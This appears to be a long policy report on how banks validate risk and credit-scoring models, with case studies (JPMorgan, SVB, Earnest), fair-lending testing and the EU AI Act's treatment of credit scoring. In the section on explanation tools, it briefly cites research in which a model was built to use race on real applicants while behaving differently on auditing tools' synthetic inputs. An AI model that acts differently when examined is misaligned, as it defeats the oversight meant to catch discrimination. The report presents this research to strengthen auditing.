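In 2012 the American bank JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare funds, held such a large position that others in the market nicknamed the trader responsible the "London Whale". One of the office's safeguards was value at risk, an estimate of the loss a portfolio should rarely exceed. A one-day figure of $100 million at the 95% level means the bank expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20.

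The office exceeded its value-at-risk limit in January 2012 and soon afterwards adopted a new model. The new model did not make the portfolio any safer, but it halved the measured risk overnight, according to *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, the investment website Insider Monkey's summary of a US Senate investigation.

Part of the explanation was a spreadsheet. JPMorgan's own report on the losses, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes it, blamed a formula error that lowered the figure. To measure how far an interest rate had moved, the modeller intended to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. For a move from 1.0% to 1.2%, the two calculations are:

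- intended: 0.2 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 18%
- actual: 0.2 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 9%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every measured movement and made the markets look calmer than they were. The new model also used a different method, so the error may not explain the whole fall in measured risk.

The bank's internal reviewers found that staff ran the model's calculation on spreadsheets and that the process was "error prone", according to the finance magazine CFO. A risk committee approved the model anyway, and the bank never upgraded its systems to automate the calculation. The 2011 guidance, which advised banks to constrain deficient models tightly, was already in force.

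The reviewers therefore had the expertise to identify the weakness but not the standing to delay the model until it was fixed. CFO also reports that some risk managers in the office did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices, and that its chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built the position. Another of the bank's models had indicated possible losses of $6.3 billion, close to the eventual total, but a risk manager dismissed that figure as "garbage", according to Insider Monkey. The bank in effect had a challenger model that strongly disagreed with its main one, but it did not act on the disagreement.

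The OCC called the way the bank had introduced the model "shocking", but only after the losses. The traders could have lost money even with an accurate model, but the faulty figure removed a warning that might have led managers to stop them sooner.

### Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology companies and their investors, failed in March 2023. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, gives several causes. The bank's customers were too similar, many of its deposits were uninsured, and its managers pursued growth without adequate controls. It had also put much of its new money into long-term securities while interest rates were low, and these lost value when rates rose.

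Banks use models to estimate such losses in advance. A simple version depends on duration, which is roughly the percentage by which something loses value when interest rates rise by one percentage point. Deposits have a duration too, because money that stays in low-interest accounts for years becomes more valuable to the bank as rates rise. The loss in the bank's net worth is approximately

(D<sub>A</sub> × A − D<sub>L</sub> × L) × Δr

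where *A* is the value of the assets, *L* is the value of the deposits, *D<sub>A</sub>* and *D<sub>L</sub>* are their durations and *Δr* is the rise in rates. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets with a duration of 5, $92 billion of deposits and $8 billion of capital. Rates then rise by two percentage points. If the deposits have a duration of 1, the loss is (500 − 92) × 0.02, or about $8.2 billion, which wipes out the bank's capital. If analysts assume a duration of 4, the estimated loss is only about $2.6 billion. Nothing in the bank has changed except a belief about how long customers will leave their money there.

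In 2022, Silicon Valley Bank changed its assumptions to give its deposits a longer duration. The Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure found that it had altered its own assumptions to "reduce how these risks were measured" instead of fully dealing with the risks, according to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). It had done the same with liquidity, its ability to pay customers who wanted their money back. The assumption about deposits proved badly wrong when customers withdrew their money very quickly.

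A new assumption can matter more than a new formula, yet it may look like routine maintenance. The bank's validators should have asked for evidence that customers would keep their deposits there, especially since most of the deposits were recent. The published findings are more about the bank's management than its validators, so they do not show whether anyone objected and was overruled.

Supervisors did not make up for the gap. From 2017 through 2021, the Federal Reserve rated the bank's liquidity as strong and its management as satisfactory despite repeatedly observing weaknesses in risk management, according to the *Key Takeaways* from its review. The inspector general concluded that supervisors had not adjusted their approach as the bank grew or scrutinised the effect of rising interest rates on its investments, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog report finds flaws in Fed’s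 supervision of SVB* (2023). Reg Report adds that the Federal Reserve had revised its framework for supervising banks in 2019, after a 2018 law (EGRRCPA) eased the rules for mid-sized banks. Lawmakers who want to treat bank supervision as a substitute for other duties should therefore be wary of good ratings.

### Whether banks' own models understate risk

JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank might be unusual, but economists have used data on many banks to test whether models that reduce a bank's capital requirement tend to be too optimistic.

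Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied individual loans in Germany. German banks switched from the standard percentages to their own models at different times, so the economists could compare loans under the two systems in the same economic conditions. An earlier version of the study found that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point lower than actual default rates. The upper figure matches the gap between 3% and 4% that would cost the example bank €600,000.

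Other results make it less likely that banks understated risk by honest mistake, for instance by fitting their models to good years before a recession. The 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* found that loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than other loans, although the models gave them lower risk weights. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew about risks that did not appear in the capital calculation. The published version found that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from doing so, a pattern that a recession alone would not produce.

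In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared banks' risk estimates for syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one company. Each bank estimates the same borrower's risk separately, so a difference between the estimates cannot come from the borrower. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate, tended to give lower ones. An early version of the paper reported differences in estimated default probability of as much as one percentage point across a loan portfolio. The method cannot establish which bank was right about a particular company, but the link with capital is unlikely to be chance.

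Together the two studies make a fairly strong case that incentives distort capital models, even at banks that must validate them. The size of the distortion is less certain, and it may have shrunk since the ECB's review. The case is weaker for a model that only approves and prices loans, because a bank that underestimates risk there loses money and so has a commercial reason to be accurate, at least about the borrowers it accepts.

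In *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, a review of the research, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favoured simpler requirements such as the leverage ratio, which sets minimum capital without using the bank's risk estimates. They also concluded that banks have less discretion when there is more distance between them and their supervisors. This is a reason not to automatically make the supervisor who knows the bank best responsible for enforcing a new law, although a more distant authority would know less about the bank's models.

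### Evidence that challenge stopped or changed a model

The ECB's review contains the clearest published examples of banks abandoning models or model changes under scrutiny. Some banks withdrew requests to change a model once they realised that the new version would not meet the requirements, and the ECB excluded five investigations from its calculations because banks had withdrawn their applications. Other banks asked to give up a model and return to a simpler method. Some improved their models before the investigators came.

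In all of these cases a supervisor was challenging the bank, or the bank knew that one soon would. Published evidence that a bank's own validators stopped a model is much harder to find. When they succeed, the bank never uses the bad model, nobody loses money and no outside body investigates, so the validation report stays in the bank's files.

### How far the record can be trusted

Published evidence on bank validation has a strong selection bias. Examination findings are confidential in the United States, and the ECB published totals for groups of banks, not results for each bank. The individual cases that become public are mostly failures, because large losses prompt parliaments and inspectors general to write reports. JPMorgan's reviewers may have rejected other bad models before 2012, and a count of scandals would miss those rejections.

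Every bank in the ECB's review had to validate its models, so we also cannot tell from the review how many more faults there would have been without validation. The German study compares banks' own models with standard percentages, rather than validated models with unvalidated ones. Comparing the same banks before and after the ECB's review would not settle the matter either. The ECB points out that the effect of its orders would be hard to separate from the effects of other new rules and of changes in loans and the economy.

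Defenders of the system can reasonably reply that thousands of findings show supervisors are doing their job, and that finding nothing would be more worrying. The ECB attributes the high number partly to its detailed method, and says some findings arose because national supervisors had previously interpreted the same rules differently or given banks too little guidance. It also concluded that banks could generally keep using their models.

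This reply works better for the supervisors than for the banks' validators. Supervisors had already approved most of the models the ECB examined, and banks were supposed to validate them regularly, yet the ECB still found basic errors such as the wrongly averaged default rates. Some validators had not been running the tests that would have revealed a problem. But validators' criticism helped the ECB decide which credit models to inspect, so they had evidently found some of the faults themselves. The most informative figure would be the share of severe faults that a bank's own validators had reported before the supervisors arrived. A fall in severe findings across repeat inspections would also be informative, if the supervisors looked equally hard each time.

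None of these investigations was designed to count people a bank had wrongly refused, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the example bank treats its applicants fairly.

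## What supervisors have found in machine-learning credit models

ECB investigators looked for models that understated a bank's losses, while examiners at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) looked at how lenders' models treated applicants. The CFPB's most detailed published findings on machine learning date from January 2025, and the federal government has since abandoned much of the legal theory behind them.

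### Card and car lenders

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, national origin, sex and age, and requires them to give anyone they refuse the specific reasons. The CFPB examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and many other lenders, for compliance. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a special edition on advanced technologies, summarises recent examinations of credit card and car lenders. The agency does not name the lenders or say how many there were, and it uses the plural even where a finding may concern only one.

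At the card lenders, examiners found worse approval and pricing outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants, and some of the scoring models contributed to the gap. The examiners then trained alternative models using open-source software designed to reduce disparities. They kept each lender's credit strategy and type of algorithm so that the alternatives would be realistic. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well as the lender's model.

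The lenders had not searched adequately for less discriminatory alternatives. The examiners directed them to test their models for disparities. Where they found any, the lenders were to document the business need the model served, set a standard for judging whether it met that need, and look for a less discriminatory model that would also meet it. The lenders had started to build this process by the time the CFPB published its findings.

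The car lenders' models sometimes used more than a thousand inputs, many unrelated to an applicant's borrowing history. Nobody had properly reviewed these inputs for fair lending risks before the developers chose them. The lenders kept any input that seemed to add accuracy without measuring how much it added, even when their own analysis showed that it was among the best predictors of a protected characteristic such as race. This was poor validation as well as a fair lending problem, since a validator would also want to know how much accuracy each input added when judging whether it was justified.

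The car lenders also had not checked the accuracy of the method they used to pick reasons for refusals from a model's score. The CFPB directed them to test it, and its examiners were still reviewing the results at the time of publication.

These findings are useful but hard to weigh, because the CFPB published no figures for the disparities or for the accuracy its alternative models lost, and it described those models only as potential replacements. The examiners' method is the strongest evidence, because they had the lenders' data and the skills to retrain the models, and so could find something that no validation report contained.

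### Testing the example model for fairness

Fair lending testing covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, for instance by using race, or a deliberate stand-in for it, as an input. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification.

Testers look for stand-ins by checking how well each input predicts an applicant's group. Suppose the example bank is considering adding the brand of the applicant's phone to its loan model. If the brand predicts ethnicity much better than chance and barely improves the default estimates, the bank should leave it out. Income is harder to judge, because it may also differ between ethnic groups but bears directly on whether someone can repay.

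Testing for disparate impact starts with outcomes. Suppose the bank runs 12,000 past applications through its model, which approves 6,000 of the 10,000 applicants from the ethnic majority and 900 of the 2,000 from a minority. The approval rates are 60% and 45%, and their ratio is

45% ÷ 60% = 0.75

Many testers look more closely when this ratio is below 0.8, a threshold that comes from 1978 US employment guidelines and is only a rule of thumb in lending. The 15-percentage-point gap in approval rates is also far too large to be luck. If both groups had the same chance of approval, their rates would typically differ by about 1.2 percentage points. With only 40 applicants in each group, the same rates would mean 24 approvals against 18, a difference that could easily happen by chance.

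The model passed its backtest, which covered only people who received loans, but it still has this gap. A better backtest would not remove the gap, because a model could estimate every applicant's risk correctly and still have a ratio of 0.75 if minority applicants had lower incomes or more debt on average.

The ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination, and an acceptable ratio can hide problems. If a bank approves 96% of one group and 92% of another, the ratio is about 0.96, which looks acceptable, but the bank refuses the second group twice as often. Testers usually also compare refusal rates, prices and default rates by group. If minority borrowers default less often than the model predicted, the model is probably overestimating their risk, as the example model does with recent immigrants.

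American lenders generally may not ask personal loan applicants about their race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses, which makes the comparison less precise. When the CFPB was rewriting its fair lending rules in 2025 and 2026, a few commenters asked it to confirm that lenders could still make these estimates to check their own compliance.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

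Under traditional disparate impact doctrine, a lender whose model produces a large disparity can defend it by showing a legitimate business need, but can still be liable if another approach would meet that need with less disparity. Consumer Reports' *Consumer groups call on CFPB to protect consumers from discriminatory algorithms* argues that machine learning makes such alternatives much easier to find because lenders can produce and compare many models quickly.

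Such alternatives often exist because the variables in credit data overlap. Income, savings and length of employment provide some of the same information about a borrower, so models that weight them differently can predict defaults almost equally well while approving different people. Developers who look only at accuracy will pick one of these models without noticing the others.

One way to search is to remove or replace inputs that widen the gap. Another is to change what the training algorithm is trying to achieve. Normally it chooses the formula with the smallest prediction error. The bank can instead ask it to minimise

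prediction error + λ × disparity

where disparity measures the gap between the groups and λ sets how much weight the gap gets. When λ is zero, the result is the original model. The bank raises λ in small steps and trains a new model each time. The algorithm needs to know each past applicant's group, or an estimate of it, during training, but the finished model does not use this information to score anyone.

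The next table shows what the example bank might find if every version approved the same number of loans. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher estimate than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The final column assumes 10,000 loans of €10,000 each, and that the bank loses 60% of each defaulted loan.

| Weight on disparity | Ranking accuracy | Approval ratio | Default rate | Extra loss per year |
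|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 0.75 | 3.00% | – |
| Low | 77.9% | 0.81 | 3.05% | €30,000 |
| Medium | 77.4% | 0.86 | 3.20% | €120,000 |
| High | 74.1% | 0.95 | 4.00% | €600,000 |

The low-weight model costs the bank €30,000 a year on €100 million of lending, so the bank would struggle to justify keeping the original. It could reasonably reject the high-weight model. Whether it could reject the medium-weight model is arguable, which is why the CFPB's examiners wanted lenders to write down their standard for an acceptable model.

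If the bank trains 500 models and picks the one with the best ratio, some of that improvement is probably luck in one set of applications, a problem validators will recognise. The bank needs to check the chosen model on applications not used in the search. The model also has to go through validation like any other, since a change that helps one group could make the model's estimates less stable or hurt another group.

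### Whether explanation tools give the right reasons

A traditional scorecard adds up points for each answer, so a lender can explain a refusal by looking at where the applicant lost points. A machine-learning model doesn't assign fixed points to each answer, because the effect of one input may depend on all the others. Lenders therefore use separate tools to estimate how much each input contributed.

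Many of these tools use Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose a typical approved applicant has an estimated default probability of 2% and a refused applicant has 8%. They differ only in income and existing debts. Giving the typical applicant the refused person's income raises the estimate to 3%, and giving them the refused person's debts instead raises it to 4%. The contribution of each input depends on the order in which the tool makes the changes:

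- income first: income adds 1 point, then debts add 5
- debts first: debts add 2 points, then income adds 4

The Shapley value is the average over all orders, so income accounts for 2.5 points and debts for 3.5. These add up to the full difference of 6 points, and the bank would name debts as the main reason.

The calculation is exact, but the reason may be misleading because the result depends on whom the bank picks as the typical applicant. With real data, the tool may also have to score unrealistic combinations of traits, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment, for which the model's estimates mean very little.

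The best-known test of tools that explain credit models was carried out in 2022 by researchers from Stanford University and FinRegLab, a non-profit organisation. They tried tools from seven companies and some open-source ones on models for approving credit card applications. To see whether a tool had found the real reasons, they changed the inputs it named and measured how far the model's estimate moved. Some tools did well, even on complex models, but different tools often named different inputs for the same person, and no tool was best at everything. The tools were worse at telling applicants what to change to be approved.

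Computer scientists have found similar limits outside lending. A group led by Satyapriya Krishna at Harvard University compared popular explanation methods and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed mostly settled such disagreements by relying on a favourite method. An earlier experiment, published in 2020, showed that a developer could hide discrimination from two widely used explanation tools. The researchers built a model that used race in its decisions about real people but not in its decisions about the artificial examples that the tools created to study it.

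These findings support the CFPB's demand that lenders test their explanations, but they don't show that lenders cannot explain refusals. The example bank could take 1,000 refused applicants, replace the inputs it gave as reasons with the values of a typical approved applicant, and count how many would then fall below the 5% cutoff. If only 400 did, the letters to the other 600 would be at best incomplete. The bank could also avoid much of the problem by using a simpler model whose reasons it can read directly, if the loss of accuracy were small.

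### The settlement with Earnest

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. Earnest denied the allegations and no court ruled on them, but the office's settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, gives far more detail about one lender's models than any bank examination does.

According to the attorney general, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate of former students at the applicant's college or university. This made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points, which affected both approvals and interest rates. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who had neither US citizenship nor a green card (permanent residence), before assessing whether they could repay. Such a rule would fall outside the 2026 definition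 of a model, so bank validators following the guidance might never look at it.

Some of the refusal letters allegedly gave the wrong reasons because staff chose them from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the educational factors in the models. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons, but that model sometimes produced none. An employee who could not see inside the scoring model then had to work out why it had refused the applicant.

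The Earnest case is only partly about AI, although the attorney general's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), presents it as an AI case. Earnest's refinancing model began as a scorecard in which people chose the inputs and weights, and Earnest dropped the default-rate input in 2017. The office alleges that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate decisions made under the refinancing model. If so, the later model would have carried forward whatever was wrong with those decisions.

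Earnest's obligations are much like those of bank model risk management. It must adopt a model risk management policy, list its models at least once a year, and record the data, algorithm and fairness tests behind each one. It must test its models and automatic rules for fairness every year, and again when events such as a model update require it. It must confirm that the reasons in its refusal letters are accurate, and it may no longer use college default rates or school rankings. It must also keep each applicant's inputs, score and outcome, and report to the attorney general for several years. An outsider could use those records to repeat the tests, but a refused applicant at a bank has no way to arrange this.

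Earnest's policy required a written certificate that each new lending criterion complied with fair lending rules. One of the company's alleged failures was that its compliance officer never received any such certificate, a problem no new test would have fixed.

### What European supervisors have learned

European supervisors have published less about how machine-learning models treat applicants. In 2025 the ECB held workshops with a group of banks about their use of AI for credit scoring and fraud detection. The banks mostly described models built from decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, and many used Shapley values to explain the results. The ECB held the workshops to understand current practice rather than to inspect individual models, and they did not lead to orders like those that followed its review of internal models. This kind of evidence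 is a good guide to what banks do, but because the banks chose what to present, it is a poor guide to whether their models work.

In 2021 the European Banking Authority, which drafts detailed banking rules for the EU, asked banks about machine learning in the models that determine their capital requirements. Its 2023 report on the answers found that few banks used complex machine learning in these models, and those that did used it mainly to rank borrowers by risk. Difficulty in explaining the results was a major obstacle. The authority recommended that banks avoid complexity that does not significantly improve accuracy, and that staff and managers understand the models well enough to challenge them. The recommendations are not binding, but supervisors already have to approve capital models, so a bank that ignored them would risk having its model rejected.

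Banks seem to have been more willing to use machine learning to approve loans than to calculate capital, plausibly because they needed permission only for the second use.

### The audit of American regulators

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the regulators instead of the lenders. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its May report, covers how financial firms use AI and how federal agencies oversee it. Most regulators were relying on existing laws, which they believed gave them generally sufficient authority, according to CU Times (2025), a credit union trade publication. Agencies such as the OCC and the CFPB had also issued some guidance and carried out examinations specifically about AI.

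The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found the main weakness at the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, the non-profit cooperatives that many Americans use instead of banks. *GAO Flags Gaps in NCUA’s Oversight of AI Use in Credit Unions* (CDO Magazine, 2025) reports that the agency's model risk guidance was limited in scope and detail and gave staff too little direction. The agency also lacked the power to examine technology companies that serve credit unions. This matters for credit scoring because a small credit union usually buys its model, and the vendor may be the only one who knows how it works. GAO recommended that the agency improve its guidance and that Congress consider giving it the power to examine these companies.

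The audit did not test any lenders' models, so it does not show how good they are. It records what the regulators believed. Their confidence in existing laws matters because federal agencies interpreted one of those laws much more narrowly over the next 14 months.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The OCC followed in July with *Fair Lending* (2025), a bulletin telling banks that its examiners would no longer look for disparate impact, though they would still look for disparate treatment. Examiners cannot ask for a bank's own disparate-impact analysis, so they would not see the example bank's 0.75 ratio unless it emerged in some other way. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee lists the notices that the FDIC and the credit union regulator issued on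 the subject within two months.

The OCC also deferred all fair lending examinations until after January 2026 and told staff to stop those in progress, according to *OCC to Halt Fair Lending Exams*, the law firm Cooley's summary of a Bloomberg Law report.

The CFPB went further and changed the binding rule, which since 21 July 2026 has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The agency had recognised disparate impact for 15 years, and the Federal Reserve had done so before it, from the 1970s. The change came 18 months after the CFPB published its findings on card lenders, whose disparities it had measured using this theory.

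In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB bases its reasoning mainly on the text of the law. The act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, but it has no language about consequences like that in the Fair Housing Act, which forbids making a home "otherwise unavailable" because of race. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. The Federal Reserve had instead relied on congressional committee reports, which the CFPB considers too weak to support the doctrine when the text does not.

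The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Opponents pointed out that a 1976 Senate report invited courts to look at the effects of a lender's practices, and that Congress rejected bills in the 1990s that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination. The act also lets courts consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which seems to imply that some violations are not. The CFPB replied that this provision could refer to different degrees of intent. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have assumed without deciding that the act allows disparate-impact claims. Two others have found that it does, but the CFPB objects that their decisions do not analyse the text.

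Opponents also warned that intent is hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. This seems right for the example bank, where a training algorithm produced the formula and nobody meant to disadvantage anyone. Supporters replied, correctly, that the ban on disparate treatment still covers a lender that deliberately uses a stand-in for race. But the ban would not cover a stand-in that the algorithm picked up without anyone at the bank noticing.

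The CFPB was also concerned that fear of liability leads lenders to consider race when they design their policies. Opponents objected that the CFPB gave no examples. The search for a less discriminatory model is arguably an example, because the algorithm needs each past applicant's group, or an estimate of it, to reduce the gap between groups. People disagree about whether this is unfair treatment. The search chooses the scoring formula partly for its effect on racial groups, although it does not favour any individual when the bank scores applications.

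### What remains of the protection

Two lawsuits could restore the old rule. Fair housing groups and two firms involved in fair lending testing, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington in May 2026. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the court to suspend the new rule during the case, the two sides will be filing arguments until 12 January 2027, and the question will probably reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association filed the other case on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for one of the organisations representing them.

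Until a court intervenes, the remaining protection depends on the type of loan and the state. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, but not over the example bank's ordinary personal loans. Some states have tried to fill the gap. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). California's legislature passed a bill to strengthen state enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*).

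Federal officials are scrutinising lenders that try to close the gap themselves. The housing department is investigating Wells Fargo's programmes to expand home ownership among households of color. In November 2026 a group of states wrote to the bank to oppose the investigation, according to *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). A lender operating in several states may therefore face legal risk whether or not it acts on a disparity.

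Some lenders will probably keep testing. Industry commenters told the CFPB that state law and the Fair Housing Act would still require them to consider the effects of their policies, and an anonymous commenter predicted little change in how banks organise compliance. But a bank that finds a ratio of 0.75 for personal loans need no longer expect a federal bank examiner to ask how it responded.

Lenders must still give specific reasons for refusing credit, because the act itself requires it and the CFPB's new rule did not change that requirement. An applicant refused on the basis of a model should therefore still learn why, even though federal rules no longer require the lender to look for a model that would have treated their group better.

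The speed of this change matters for any general AI law that relies on a sector regime. Suppose a state had passed a law in early 2025 that treated compliance with federal fair lending rules as compliance with its own ban on algorithmic discrimination. By August 2026, lenders could have met the state's requirement without testing for disparate impact, even though the state had not amended its law.

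## Where the two sets of rules overlap and where they do not

A lawmaker can let one set of rules substitute for another only where both cover the same systems and impose similar duties. Bank model rules and the EU AI Act overlap only partly in both respects. Model risk management applies to a bank's complex models whatever their use, from loan approvals to trading limits. The AI Act applies to AI systems in every industry but imposes its full duties only on listed uses, of which credit scoring is the main one for banks.

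### Four systems compared

| System | Bank model rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The example bank's loan model | Apply | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
| A model of trading losses | Apply, with extra conditions if it sets capital requirements | No high-risk duties |
| A generative AI assistant | Outside the American guidance | Disclosure duties, plus high-risk duties if it helps judge who gets credit |
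| A non-bank lender's credit score | Rarely apply | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |

Bank model risk rules cover the loan model because it is a complex statistical model in a bank, and general AI laws cover it because it decides who gets credit. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes the harm as credit scoring that denies people the opportunity to obtain a loan.

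A model that estimates trading losses, such as the one JPMorgan used in 2012, can affect billions of dollars. EU banks need their supervisor's permission to base capital requirements on one. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to such a model, even if the bank built it with machine learning, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include evaluating a portfolio. If the model is wrong, depositors and taxpayers may suffer, but only after the bank has lost money.

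A generative AI assistant is outside the American model risk guidance. In the EU, it comes under the AI Act's transparency rules, which became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (PYMNTS, *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Put Financial Institutions on Compliance Front Line*, 2026). Customers should therefore know when they are chatting with a machine. The postponement of the high-risk duties did not change this date (Clancy, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, 2026).

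Whether the bank has heavier duties depends on what it does with the assistant. The best guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Under this draft, a chatbot that helps people fill in a loan application is not high-risk, even if it tells them how particular answers might affect their chances. But if a loan officer uploaded an application and asked the assistant whether the applicant could repay, the assistant would be evaluating creditworthiness. By using a general-purpose assistant this way, the bank could take on a provider's duties, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). The vendor might have them too, because the Commission would presume that a broadly marketed assistant is meant for high-risk uses unless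 the vendor's contracts, instructions and advertising consistently rule them out.

The American guidance thus excludes a type of technology, while the AI Act's rules depend on how a system is used. If a bank uses a language model to read employment letters for its loan model, the American guidance covers only the loan model. The draft EU guidelines would treat both as one high-risk system, because their joint output influences the decision about an applicant. The European approach fits the risk better here, because if the language model misreads a letter from a foreign employer, the estimate for that applicant will be wrong however carefully validators tested the loan model's formula.

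The AI Act also covers non-bank lenders and companies that only produce scores. In one of the draft's examples, a credit agency's system is high-risk even though another firm uses the score to decide on a loan, a home or a phone contract. The American agencies wrote their model risk guidance for banks, and the student lender Earnest took on similar duties only through its settlement with Massachusetts. EU bank supervisors approve the models banks use to calculate capital, but most non-bank lenders have no such models. For many of these lenders, the AI Act will probably be the first law that requires them to test and document a credit model systematically.

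### What counts as credit scoring

The draft guidelines define creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay, and a credit score as any representation of it, whether a number, a ranking or a label. A system that evaluates creditworthiness or produces a credit score for an essential service is high-risk even if a human reviews its output. The example bank's model would therefore still be high-risk if a loan officer confirmed every decision.

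Setting prices does not by itself make a system high-risk. The example bank's model both accepts applicants and sets their interest rates, so the whole system is high-risk. The law firm William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that if the bank moved pricing into a separate system, that system would be outside the high-risk list even if it used the credit score as an input. Suppose the pricing system overestimated the risk of recent immigrants and charged them two extra percentage points. Each would pay up to €200 more a year on a €10,000 loan, and none of the high-risk duties would apply to the pricing system. Bank validators would still test it, but mainly to check whether the bank charges enough.

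The purpose of the loan also matters. Ordinary loans, mortgages, credit card limits and bank accounts count as essential, but the draft excludes premium credit cards and special loans such as holiday loans. To use this exclusion, a lender has to show that it intends the system only for non-essential services. The example bank's customers can spend their loans on anything, so its model is covered. DLA Piper expects some people to object that including mortgages and general consumer loans is too broad. That objection seems weak, since these are the loans people most need, and a person wrongly refused one may have to rent for longer or borrow at a much higher rate.

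Loans to companies are not on the high-risk list, even when the bank checks the owner who backs the loan. Sole traders are harder to classify. They count as individuals, but a system that scores them only on business data does not evaluate a person. If the small-business team reused the bank's loan model to score shop owners, that use would very probably be high-risk, because it would draw on their personal incomes and repayment histories.

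Most of the other models in a bank's inventory are outside too. The draft mentions systems that monitor existing loans for early signs of default, value collateral or choose customers for marketing. The example bank's loss-reserve model would therefore need validation but not a conformity assessment, even though it uses the loan model's estimates.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The European Commission took comments until 23 July 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The compliance software company Secure Privacy reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final text by the end of the year, but none had appeared by early December.

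### The fraud exception

Under the Commission's draft, the Act's exception for fraud detection covers only systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud. A tool that spots forged payslips or altered bank statements qualifies, even if the bank also uses its results to assess creditworthiness. Systems for detecting money laundering do not qualify, but they are usually outside the high-risk list anyway because they do not assess whether someone can repay. Life and health insurance have no matching exception, so an insurer's risk assessment system stays high-risk even if it also detects fraud.

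The exception has a cost for honest applicants. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and a tool catches 80 of them but also flags 2% of the other 9,900. It then flags

80 + 198 = 278 applications

of which 198, or 71%, are honest. If the bank refused everyone the tool flagged, those 198 people would lose access to a loan just as surely as if the credit model had rejected them. Bank model rules give them some protection, because false alarms also cost the bank customers, and so does data protection law.

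Some systems are hard to classify as either fraud detection or creditworthiness assessment. Lenders often treat a borrower who never makes the first payment as a likely fraudster, and they build models to predict which borrowers will do this. Such a model also estimates willingness to pay, which is half of the Commission's definition of creditworthiness. The draft's test is whether a system mainly looks for unusual patterns or mainly assesses a person's ability or willingness to repay, and a lender could probably describe this model either way.

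### Models that also set capital requirements

According to the AI Act's preamble, AI systems that banks use under EU law to calculate capital requirements should not count as high-risk. This exclusion is hard to apply because those systems also influence lending decisions: the capital rules require a bank's internal risk ratings to play an essential role in approving credit, so that the bank does not use one set of estimates for its supervisor and another for its business.

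The Commission's draft deals with this by assessing each system separately. If one system both scores applicants and feeds the capital calculation, it is high-risk whatever its main purpose. If the bank has two systems, only the one that scores applicants is high-risk, even if one supplies data to the other. Whether a bank has one system or two can depend on how it arranged its software. The draft leaves that question to a case-by-case assessment of components, objectives, inputs and outputs.

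In an opinion of 13 March 2026, the European Central Bank (2026) warned that a banking supervisor and a market surveillance authority could give conflicting instructions about such closely linked models, particularly since the two authorities would probably assess the models at different times. It added that sharing information would help but would not remove the underlying problem.

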